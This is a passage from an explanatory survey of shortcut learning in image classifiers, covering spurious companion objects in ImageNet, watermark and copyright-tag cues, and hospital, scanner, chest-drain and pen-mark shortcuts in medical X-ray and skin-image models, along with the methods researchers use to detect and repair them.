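Singh and colleagues could look up co-occurring objects because COCO-Stuff labels them. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so researchers have to discover these objects first. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for them by examining the neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

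For each of 232 classes, one study took the five neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer that added most to the class's score. Paid workers saw the five pictures to which each neuron responded most strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the pictures altered to amplify the pattern. Five workers judged whether the neuron focused on the labelled object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as spurious for that class if most of them chose a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 pairs of class and neuron, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. All five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

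The next step tested whether ordinary networks use these cues. For each pair, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training pictures of the class with the strongest response and used the heatmap as a mask *m*, with values from 0 to 1. They then added noise only where the mask was high:

altered picture = *x* + σ(*z* ⊙ *m*)

Here *x* is the picture, *z* is random noise, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and σ sets the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.25 the picture stays easy to recognise. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost on the 65 pictures.

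| Class | Marked cue | Accuracy on the class's training pictures | Loss after noise on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band aid | Fingers | 81.0% | 41.5 points |
| Plate | Food | 64.5% | 36.9 points |
| Titi (a monkey) | Tree branches | 58.7% | 30.8 points |
| Junco (a bird) | Tree branches | 97.0% | 9.2 points |
| Drake | Water | 95.5% | 41.5 points |

For the drake, noise on the region of any of the three neurons that workers had marked as part of the bird lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. However, heatmaps differ in size, so the same σ adds more noise to some regions than to others. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with stronger noise on the smaller regions and report similar trends, though their results vary by class. The drake result holds, as the stronger noise on the bird lowered accuracy by no more than 16.9 points. The order reverses for the house finch, where noise on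 the spurious region lowered accuracy by 24.6 points and an equal amount on the bird lowered it by 60.0. It also reverses for the jacamar and the coucal, two other birds. The matched comparison is fairer, so a large loss at σ = 0.25 does not by itself show that a network relies on the accompanying object more than on the target.

Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

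Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, across 357 classes, including all five neurons for 15 classes. The same pattern can be core for one class and spurious for another. A mountain is the object for "volcano" and "valley" but only appears alongside the object for "ski" and "marmot".

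The researchers had more than a million masks, enough to train on as well. During training, they added noise outside the core regions and penalised the network for sensitivity to the noisy areas. Accuracy on images with this noise rose by 12 points, and accuracy on images without it did not fall. The test used the same kind of noise as the training, so part of the gain may be tolerance of noise. The researchers did not want the network to ignore accompanying objects altogether, because these can be good evidence, as when a matchstick's flame is so bright that it hides the stick.

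### Companions that trigger a class on their own

A network that uses fingers to help recognise a plaster may still need to see the plaster. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for a worse failure, in which the network gives an object's label to a picture that contains the spurious feature but not the object. They call such a feature harmful.

They distinguish two ways this can happen. A bird feeder appears in ImageNet's training set only with hummingbirds, so nothing teaches the network that a feeder without a bird is not a hummingbird. A water jet appears with both fireboats and fountains but more often with one of them, so the network is more likely to predict that class when an image contains a jet. Mistaking an empty feeder for a hummingbird may not lower accuracy on the usual test set, which has few or no pictures of empty feeders.

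Neuhaus and colleagues began their search with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, as in Salient ImageNet. For each training picture of a class, they multiplied each value in the last hidden layer by its weight for that class. They then separated groups of pictures within the class using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of numbers varies. One component for "hummingbird" corresponded to feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training pictures, and another corresponded to parts of feeders, which were visible in a further 15%.

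Each component adds an amount α to the class's score. The researchers began with a plain grey image and changed it slightly to make α as large as possible. If the result looked like a feeder and the network classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder was probably harmful. A person inspected ten components per class, taking about 45 seconds for each class and 13 hours in all. After a second person's check, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

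Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real web photographs that showed the accompanying objects without the targets. Four ImageNet networks labelled feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, even when there were bees on the feeders and "bee" is itself an ImageNet class. The researchers used the same components to find these photographs, which favours pictures that trigger the error. The error therefore occurs in ordinary pictures and in networks other than the one used for the search, but these photographs can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in pictures of feeders generally.

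Their repair, SpuFix, needs no retraining. It subtracts the helpful part of each spurious component from the class's score:

new score = old score − Σ max(α, 0)

The sum covers the spurious components of that class. Negative contributions are left in place because they have a different meaning. The repair can be applied to another network by finding the direction in its last hidden layer along which activations rise and fall with α across the training images. The paper reports that this reduces reliance on co-occurring objects, even in vision transformers, with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy.

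### Ranking photographs by the strength of the cue

Noise and web searches both add material that ImageNet does not contain. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, instead sorted the pictures already in each class by how strongly the spurious cues appear. Their score for a picture *x* reuses the neurons that workers had marked as spurious:

spuriosity(*x*) = average over the class's spurious neurons of (*r*(*x*) − μ) ÷ s

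For each neuron, *r*(*x*) is its response to picture *x*, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its responses across the class. Pictures of rhinoceros beetles on a human hand rank high, and pictures of the beetles without a hand rank low. A network's spurious gap for a class is its accuracy on the high-ranked pictures minus its accuracy on the low-ranked ones.

All 89 models tested did worse overall on the low-ranked pictures. The gaps for individual classes were highly correlated across models. The researchers conclude that the training data influences this bias far more than the training method does.

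In some classes the gap was negative because the companion object is even more closely associated with another class. Many of the high-ranked pictures in these classes were mislabeled or showed several objects.

Low-ranked pictures may also be harder for reasons other than the missing companion, such as object size. *Corner Cases* finds that ImageNet's objects tend to be large and central, and that the spurious cues around them are stronger when the objects are smaller or off-center. *Hard ImageNet* helps address this problem by providing object outlines for ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, so an experimenter can delete the object and check whether the network still reports it.

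Both the gap and the noise test indicate that CLIP models rely heavily on spurious cues, but they give conflicting results for adversarial training. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found that it made ResNets more sensitive to noise on spurious regions, whereas adversarially trained models had the smallest gaps in the rankings. The rankings are the better guide to behaviour on ordinary pictures because they use unedited photographs, while the noise results may partly reflect how each network handles noise.

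Wang, Moayeri and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of existing models, using low-ranked pictures. This closed the gaps with little loss of validation accuracy. Since the earlier layers were unchanged, they must already have encoded enough information about the object itself.

Vision-language models have similar gaps. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose 32 objects or settings that might appear with each of 100 ImageNet classes, then compared how well models recognised the class with and without each one. For the tench, a fish that anglers catch, the largest gap in LLaVA 1.6 was 18.0 points, for a fishing rod, while the largest in GPT-4o mini was 5.3 points, for reeds. For the great white shark, the largest gap in Qwen2-VL was 7.3 points, for a boat. Each figure is the largest of 32 comparisons, so chance probably inflates the smaller ones.

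## Watermarks, logos and copyright text on photographs

Unlike backgrounds and companion objects, watermarks and copyright lines are not part of the photographed scene. A photographer, agency or shop adds them afterwards, often to pictures of one kind of subject, so a mark can come to predict that subject's label. People tend to overlook these marks because they are small and irrelevant to the subject, but a network may learn them easily because they look much the same every time.

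### The copyright tag on the horses

Pascal VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a short copyright text near the edge of the frame. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and participants did not notice the tags for many years.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two classifiers that both did well on the benchmark. One was a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. For each decision, the researchers computed a relevance map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the class score.

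Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the score for "horse" and passes it backwards through the classifier, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* in the later layer, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* contributed to the value of unit *j*. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value. The first input then receives a relevance of 4.5 and the second 1.5. Each step only divides up the relevance, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score, at least approximately.

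On a tagged horse picture, the CNN's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. Such a map shows where the evidence is but not why it matters, as Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the CNN's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

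Neural networks can also learn to use the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the tag had high relevance for a VGG-16 network trained on the same benchmark, though the evidence is a relevance map of a single picture.

Looking through thousands of maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by similarity. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures, so the grouping depends on where a cue lies as well as what it is. The same procedure showed that the CNN partly recognised aeroplanes by the filler added to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. People had missed this when they looked through the CNN's maps.

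### The watermark on the cartons

ImageNet has a similar problem in its "carton" class. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the class's training pictures have Chinese writing across the centre, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. Relevance maps showed a ResNet-50 focusing on the writing. None of the class's validation pictures has such a mark, and the network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% across all classes.

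A mark can influence a network strongly even if most pictures of the class lack it. In an invented example, a mark appears on 10% of carton pictures and 0.1% of all others, which makes it 100 times as common on cartons. Suppose the other contents of a picture suggest a 10% chance that it shows a carton, and the mark is independent of those contents. The chance rises to about 92% if the mark is present and falls only to about 9% if it is absent. A network that learns this rule becomes much more accurate on marked pictures and loses almost no accuracy on the rest. The training set also contains few marked pictures of other objects that could correct the rule.

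#### ImageNet-W

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, over the centre of every ImageNet validation picture. The networks responded to it even though its wording differs from the factory names in the training set, so the presence of writing seems to matter more than its content.

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the ordinary photographs to 49.4% on the watermarked ones, while its accuracy on the carton class rose by 40 points, to 88%. The table gives both changes for some of the 19 models that Li and colleagues compared.

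| Model | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Change with the mark, all classes | Change with the mark, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| RegNet (a large CNN) | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet | A billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 83.3% | −6.5 | +18 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
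| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of all 19 | | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

On its own, the fall in accuracy across all classes is a poor measure of the carton shortcut. The watermark raised the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which is probably too small an increase to account for most of the 26.7-point fall. The watermark also covers part of the object and may push the network towards other classes. The CLIP model trained on LAION-400M lost 4.9 points although its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.03 points.

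The change in accuracy on cartons is more specific evidence of reliance on the watermark, because a mark that merely hid part of the object would lower accuracy on cartons too. By this measure, the ViTs trained on ImageNet depend on the watermark nearly as much as ResNet-50 does, even though they lose far less accuracy overall. But the carton class has only 50 validation pictures, so each picture counts for two percentage points, and the difference between +12 and +16 is two pictures.

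Training on web data reduced the effect but did not remove it. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web pictures and captions used to train some CLIP models. They suspect that cartons and Chinese writing are linked on the web itself, in which case collecting more web pictures would not break the link. All the models compared date from 2022 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

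Retraining on watermarked pictures worked better than changing the architecture. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with watermarks added at random, so that the mark no longer predicted any class. The model then lost 5.8 points on ImageNet-W, compared with 25.4 when the last layer was retrained on ordinary pictures, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 76.3%. The gain on cartons fell from 30 points to 14. This method requires someone to know about the mark in advance, and it can leave reliance on other cues unchanged or slightly increase it.

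### Other classes that respond to the mark

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether cartons were the only class affected. They used 998 sample pictures from ImageNet, after discarding two that already had Chinese watermarks. They made four copies of each picture and added seven random characters at a random place, with Chinese characters on one copy, Latin letters on another, Hindi characters on the third and digits on the fourth. They then ran the pictures through 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNets, VGG networks, DenseNets and two transformers.

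Their detection score treats each of a network's 1,000 output classes as a watermark detector. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture gets a higher value for that class than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A score of 0.5 means the class's value does not distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, and 1 means every marked picture gets a higher value than every unmarked one. A score near 0 also shows sensitivity, because the mark then lowers the class's value.

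Chinese marks produced much higher scores than Latin letters, Hindi letters or digits. The classes that responded most to those three were ones that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The classes that responded to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no special connection with writing. These are all goods for sale, so sellers' watermarks on product photographs may explain the link. The Chinese mark also consistently lowered the scores of some other classes, so the absence of a Chinese watermark in effect counts as evidence for them.

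In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese watermarks, depending on the threshold for sensitivity. A watermark does not necessarily change the prediction to one of these classes, because it can raise the output for "broom" in almost every picture and still leave it far below the output for the correct class. The result is consistent with the ImageNet-W figures, where "carton" alone seemed unable to explain the whole drop in accuracy.

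#### Networks built on ImageNet models

Developers often reuse a network trained on ImageNet by keeping its layers fixed and training only a new last layer for their task. The new classifier can then respond to watermarks even if the pictures used to train it contain none, because the reused layers already have units that detect them. Bykov and colleagues tested this with a DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes. Some of the new output classes responded strongly to Chinese characters.

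The repair ranks the units just before the last layer by how well each one separates marked from unmarked pictures, deletes the most sensitive ones and trains the new last layer on the rest. Deleting 0.5% of the units greatly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to the mark, and deleting up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. This suggests that a small number of units carry most of the watermark signal and that the task does not need them. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary pictures and how strongly the outputs reacted to marks, so it does not show how many more marked pictures the repaired network classifies correctly.

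### Raising the share of marked pictures

The horse tags and carton marks were already in the data, so nobody could vary how common they were. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) added watermarks themselves to 10% of the horse training pictures from ImageNet, then trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras. Its accuracy of about 95% on both training and test pictures did not reveal a problem.

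They then divided the training pictures into named parts, edited one part at a time and counted how often the model's prediction changed. They used an image generator to paint over the watermarks and blurred most other parts. Removing a detected watermark changed the prediction in 24.5% of cases, the highest rate for any part that occurred in at least 20 pictures. But few pictures had a watermark, so removing it changed the prediction in only 1.2% of all training pictures, compared with 5.3% for trees. Someone checking pictures one by one would probably notice the effect of trees long before that of watermarks.

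In a later experiment, Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained a series of CNNs, each with a larger share of watermarked zebra pictures than the last. The watermarks varied in text and corner but kept the same colour and size. They tested each network on the same pictures with and without watermarks. They also used relevance maps to rank the watermark against 11 parts of the animal, such as eyes, mane and hooves.

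The maps showed that the watermark had a strong influence once 15% of the zebra pictures had one. Accuracy on the two test versions stayed similar until the share passed 25%, after which the difference grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At 50 points, the network labelled every picture with a watermark a zebra and every picture without one a horse, so it got all the watermarked test pictures right and half of the unmarked ones.

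When most zebras are unmarked, a network still needs the stripes to classify them, so it learns both cues. Once nearly all zebras are marked, the mark alone is enough to fit the training set. The maps show the shortcut before the accuracy figures do, partly because of how the networks were tested. The marked version of the test set cannot have included marked horses, because the network that relied only on the mark would have misclassified them. A network trained with 15% of its zebras marked might already label a marked horse a zebra, as the Fisher vector classifier labelled the Ferrari a horse, and these accuracy figures would not change.

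### Models trained without class labels

In all the cases so far except CLIP, the network was trained on class labels, and using the mark helped it predict them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same fault in models that learn without class labels. They compared CLIP with SimCLR and a similar method, Barlow Twins.

CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins output a list of numbers describing a picture and have no class score to trace back. The researchers therefore explained why two pictures get similar descriptions. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to both pictures and combined the results to show which pairs of regions make the descriptions similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, the similarity in CLIP came largely from a logo in the lower left corner of both, while in SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came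 from the trucks.

They then trained a simple classifier on each model's descriptions to separate ImageNet's eight truck classes, and tested it again with a logo on every picture. All the models were versions of ResNet-50.

| Model | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, units that respond most to text removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
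| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with ImageNet labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The second row shows a repair similar to that of Bykov and colleagues, but made inside an early layer of CLIP itself, so any classifier built on the repaired model benefits without a separate fix. The repair removed almost all of the loss, although it might harm tasks that require a model to read.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the fault comes less from the data than from the training method. CLIP matches pictures with captions, and writing in a picture often helps to identify its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins only compare altered copies of a picture, so attending to text helps them less. But on ImageNet's fish classes they focused on the anglers, and Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on a balanced set in which every picture contained a person. Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation is plausible,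 but CLIP also learned from a different collection of pictures, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions, responded to writing on chest X-rays. Researchers used its descriptions of scans from two sources to train a COVID-19 classifier. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, and correctly classified every scan from the US National Institutes of Health, all of which were negative. On the other source, a public collection with both positive and negative scans, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative scans, though this was only 10 of 25. Relevance maps traced the similarity between positive scans to text-like annotations they shared, but the two sources differ in more than their annotations.

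## Traces of scanners, hospitals and file formats

Equipment and file processing leave traces across a whole image, and many of them are harder to spot than a watermark, which sits in one place and is visible to a person who looks for it. X-ray machines and their software produce images with different contrast and sharpness, and archives resize and compress files in different ways. Technicians also use different side markers, which are metal tokens that show the patient's left or right.

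These traces do no harm if every class comes from the same mix of sources. They predict the label when a dataset draws its classes from different places or combines hospitals with different rates of disease. The way staff take an X-ray can also reflect how ill the patient is. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to leave the ward often have a portable X-ray, with the beam passing from front to back. The direction of the beam, or projection, can therefore help a network predict disease even without information from the lungs.

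### Recognising the hospital

The pneumonia detector in the first section learned to identify hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained it on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used scans from Indiana University's network as an outside test (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of scans were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

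The table gives the AUC, the same kind of score Bykov and colleagues used for watermarks. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a scan with pneumonia above one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Trained on | NIH test scans | Mount Sinai test scans | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
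| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The detector trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test scans but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital. It gained the difference by ranking Mount Sinai scans above NIH scans. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. About 91.5% of the pneumonia scans come from Mount Sinai (*p*), and about 79.9% of the others come from the NIH (*q*). The rule ranks a pair correctly when both of these hold, and it has to guess when the two scans come from the same hospital:

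AUC = *pq* + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*] = (*p* + *q*) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 on their test scans for a rule that ranked scans by hospital alone. The combined detector's drop from 0.931 on the pooled scans to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly a sign that the pooled score was too high. The combined detector did better in Indiana than either single-hospital detector, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the margin of error is wide.

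To test the effect of disease rates directly, the researchers drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
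| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The detector did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the label. Its Indiana score was lower in all four unbalanced cases than in the balanced case, though the margins of error overlap.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. The side markers strongly influenced its predictions, but it could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that differences in image processing or compression may explain this.

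Training and using a detector at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network distinguished portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose files were stored with black and white reversed.

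Some of the gap between hospitals comes from differences in labelling. Mount Sinai's labelling software marked a scan as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. A network that learns to recognise the hospital is therefore partly learning how its scans were labelled.

### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of outside testing

In 2020 many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. In the second, both classes came from the Valencia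 region of Spain, but the negative scans came from one hospital and were collected earlier.

Detectors trained on either dataset did well on new images from the same dataset and badly on images from the other. Those trained on the first lost half their predictive performance on the second. The gap was just as large for simpler networks. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients whose lungs looked normal did not cause it.

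Relevance maps often highlighted side markers, image edges and the patient's shoulders. The researchers then edited these features. Swapping the side markers between one negative and one positive scan multiplied the negative scan's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive scan's odds by about 280. Moving the shoulders of a negative scan to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive scans, multiplied its odds by about 700. Changing randomly chosen patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These examples show that the detectors can respond strongly to such cues, but a few scans are not enough to show how often the cues determine the prediction.

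Testing on scans from another hospital is the usual safeguard against shortcuts, but it reveals one only if the cue stops predicting the label there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the projection and the patient's sex just as well in scans from new hospitals. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative scans in both datasets. A detector that relied on position would therefore keep some of its accuracy in the outside test without detecting any disease.

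DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of the performance that did not transfer to the other dataset, but not how much of the rest came from cues shared by both datasets, so "a minority" is a judgement. The scans did contain some real signs of the disease. A separate image generator, trained to turn negative scans into positive ones, made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and borders.

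### Isolating contrast and sharpness

Shortcuts based on contrast and sharpness are harder to remove than a side marker, which a developer can crop out, because contrast and sharpness extend across the lungs and disease itself appears as a change in contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check a dataset for these shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it.

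Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal finding and divided them at random into two halves. They changed the contrast of every image in one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart, then did the same with sharpness. Neither half contains disease, so the network can succeed only by detecting the change. They call such a network a shortcut detective.

A detective must pass two tests. Both use a private collection from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, whose positive and negative COVID-19 scans come from the same hospitals and months and so should not differ in contrast or sharpness. In the first test, the detective must fail to separate the classes on the unaltered scans, which shows that it does not respond to COVID-19 itself. In the second, the researchers alter the contrast or sharpness of one class, and the detective must separate the classes almost perfectly. Detectives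 built on five kinds of network scored AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on the first test and separated the classes completely on the second.

The qualified detectives then examined other datasets. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction means that the two classes differ in the property.

| Dataset | Classes compared | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | COVID-19 positive and negative | 0.84 | 0.81 |
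| University of Wisconsin | COVID-19 positive and negative | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | COVID-19 positive and negative | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | COVID-19 positive and negative | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RoentGen and MIMIC | Real and computer-generated normal scans | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Computer scientists released the public COVIDx dataset, while medical professionals curated the other three COVID-19 collections. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on those three. A model trained on the Henry Ford scans scored 0.78 on its own test images and a similar 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

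The collapse of the COVIDx model is consistent with what the detectives flagged, but COVIDx may have other faults, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Certification also depends on the Henry Ford collection being clean. The steady results of the model trained on it support that assumption. A detective can detect only the property it was trained on, so a clean result is not evidence about side markers or projection.

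### Chest drains and pen marks

Treatment can also leave traces in medical images. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain is easy to see, but the collapse can be subtle. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

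The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so they had the most influence on the overall figure. Untreated patients most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not edit the images to add or remove drains, so part of the difference may come from untreated cases being harder to see. Zech and colleagues point out that a drain shortcut might also go undetected in tests at other hospitals, because drains are standard treatment. Such a detector could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients arriving at an emergency department.

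A radiologist had to spend time finding the drains. Automatically grouping the pneumothorax scans by the network's internal representations took less work and gave a hint of the problem. Drains appeared in 17% of the scans in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to such grouping because training encourages networks to discard differences in image acquisition. This matters less for shortcuts, since training does not encourage a network to discard a trace that predicts the label. Checking accuracy by age, sex or other recorded attributes is easier still, but hospital records may not mention the drain or scanner setting that causes the failure.

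Surgical pen marks can have a similar effect in photographs of skin. Doctors may outline a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink can become associated with melanoma in the images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites an experiment in which a network that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them was marked. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it recognised as harmless, fell significantly. Such false alarms could lead to unnecessary surgery.

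### Hiding the organ

To test for an unknown shortcut, a researcher can hide the part of the image that a doctor would examine. If a network still detects the disease, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that DeGrave and colleagues used for negative scans. They trained networks on five versions of the images: the full scan, the scan with the lungs blacked out, the scan with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, only the lungs, and only the rectangle. Blacking out the rectangle also hides the shape of the lungs, which a lung-shaped cut-out would reveal.

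Networks trained and tested on scans with the rectangle removed reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the projection scored 0.72 and 0.60, so these cannot explain the whole result. Networks trained on full scans did better on scans without lungs than on scans showing only the lungs.

Some signs of disease can appear outside the lungs. The heart is visible there, so a doctor could diagnose an enlarged heart, and fluid may collect beyond the mask's edge. To check how much a person could see, the researchers showed a radiology resident 75 images across the five versions. In the images without the lung region, he found two of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart. This supports the researchers' view that the networks used cues without medical meaning, but the sample is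 small.

On NIH scans, the networks trained on scans without lungs fell to AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, close to guessing. This looks like a shortcut failing to transfer, but unfamiliar lungs may have caused part of the fall, because the test used full scans, which these networks had never seen. The networks trained on full scans also dropped, to between 0.56 and 0.72.

Masking can miss a shortcut inside the organ. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors judge it partly by the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially by how much of the disc its central hollow takes up. The networks scored 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, with the disc hidden, so they passed the masking test.

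The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc in one class at a time. A small enlargement was enough for the network trained on discs alone to reach an AUC of 1.0. The network seems to have relied on disc size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. The enlarged mask also shows a ring of tissue around the disc, which could have contributed to the result.

### Adding a disease to a scan

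*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that makes the opposite edit. It uses an image generator to add a disease to a real X-ray from a written instruction while keeping the patient's anatomy. The researchers added one finding at a time to scans that had none and checked whether models also raised their predictions for other diseases. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited scans realistic. For the six diseases the researchers kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases.

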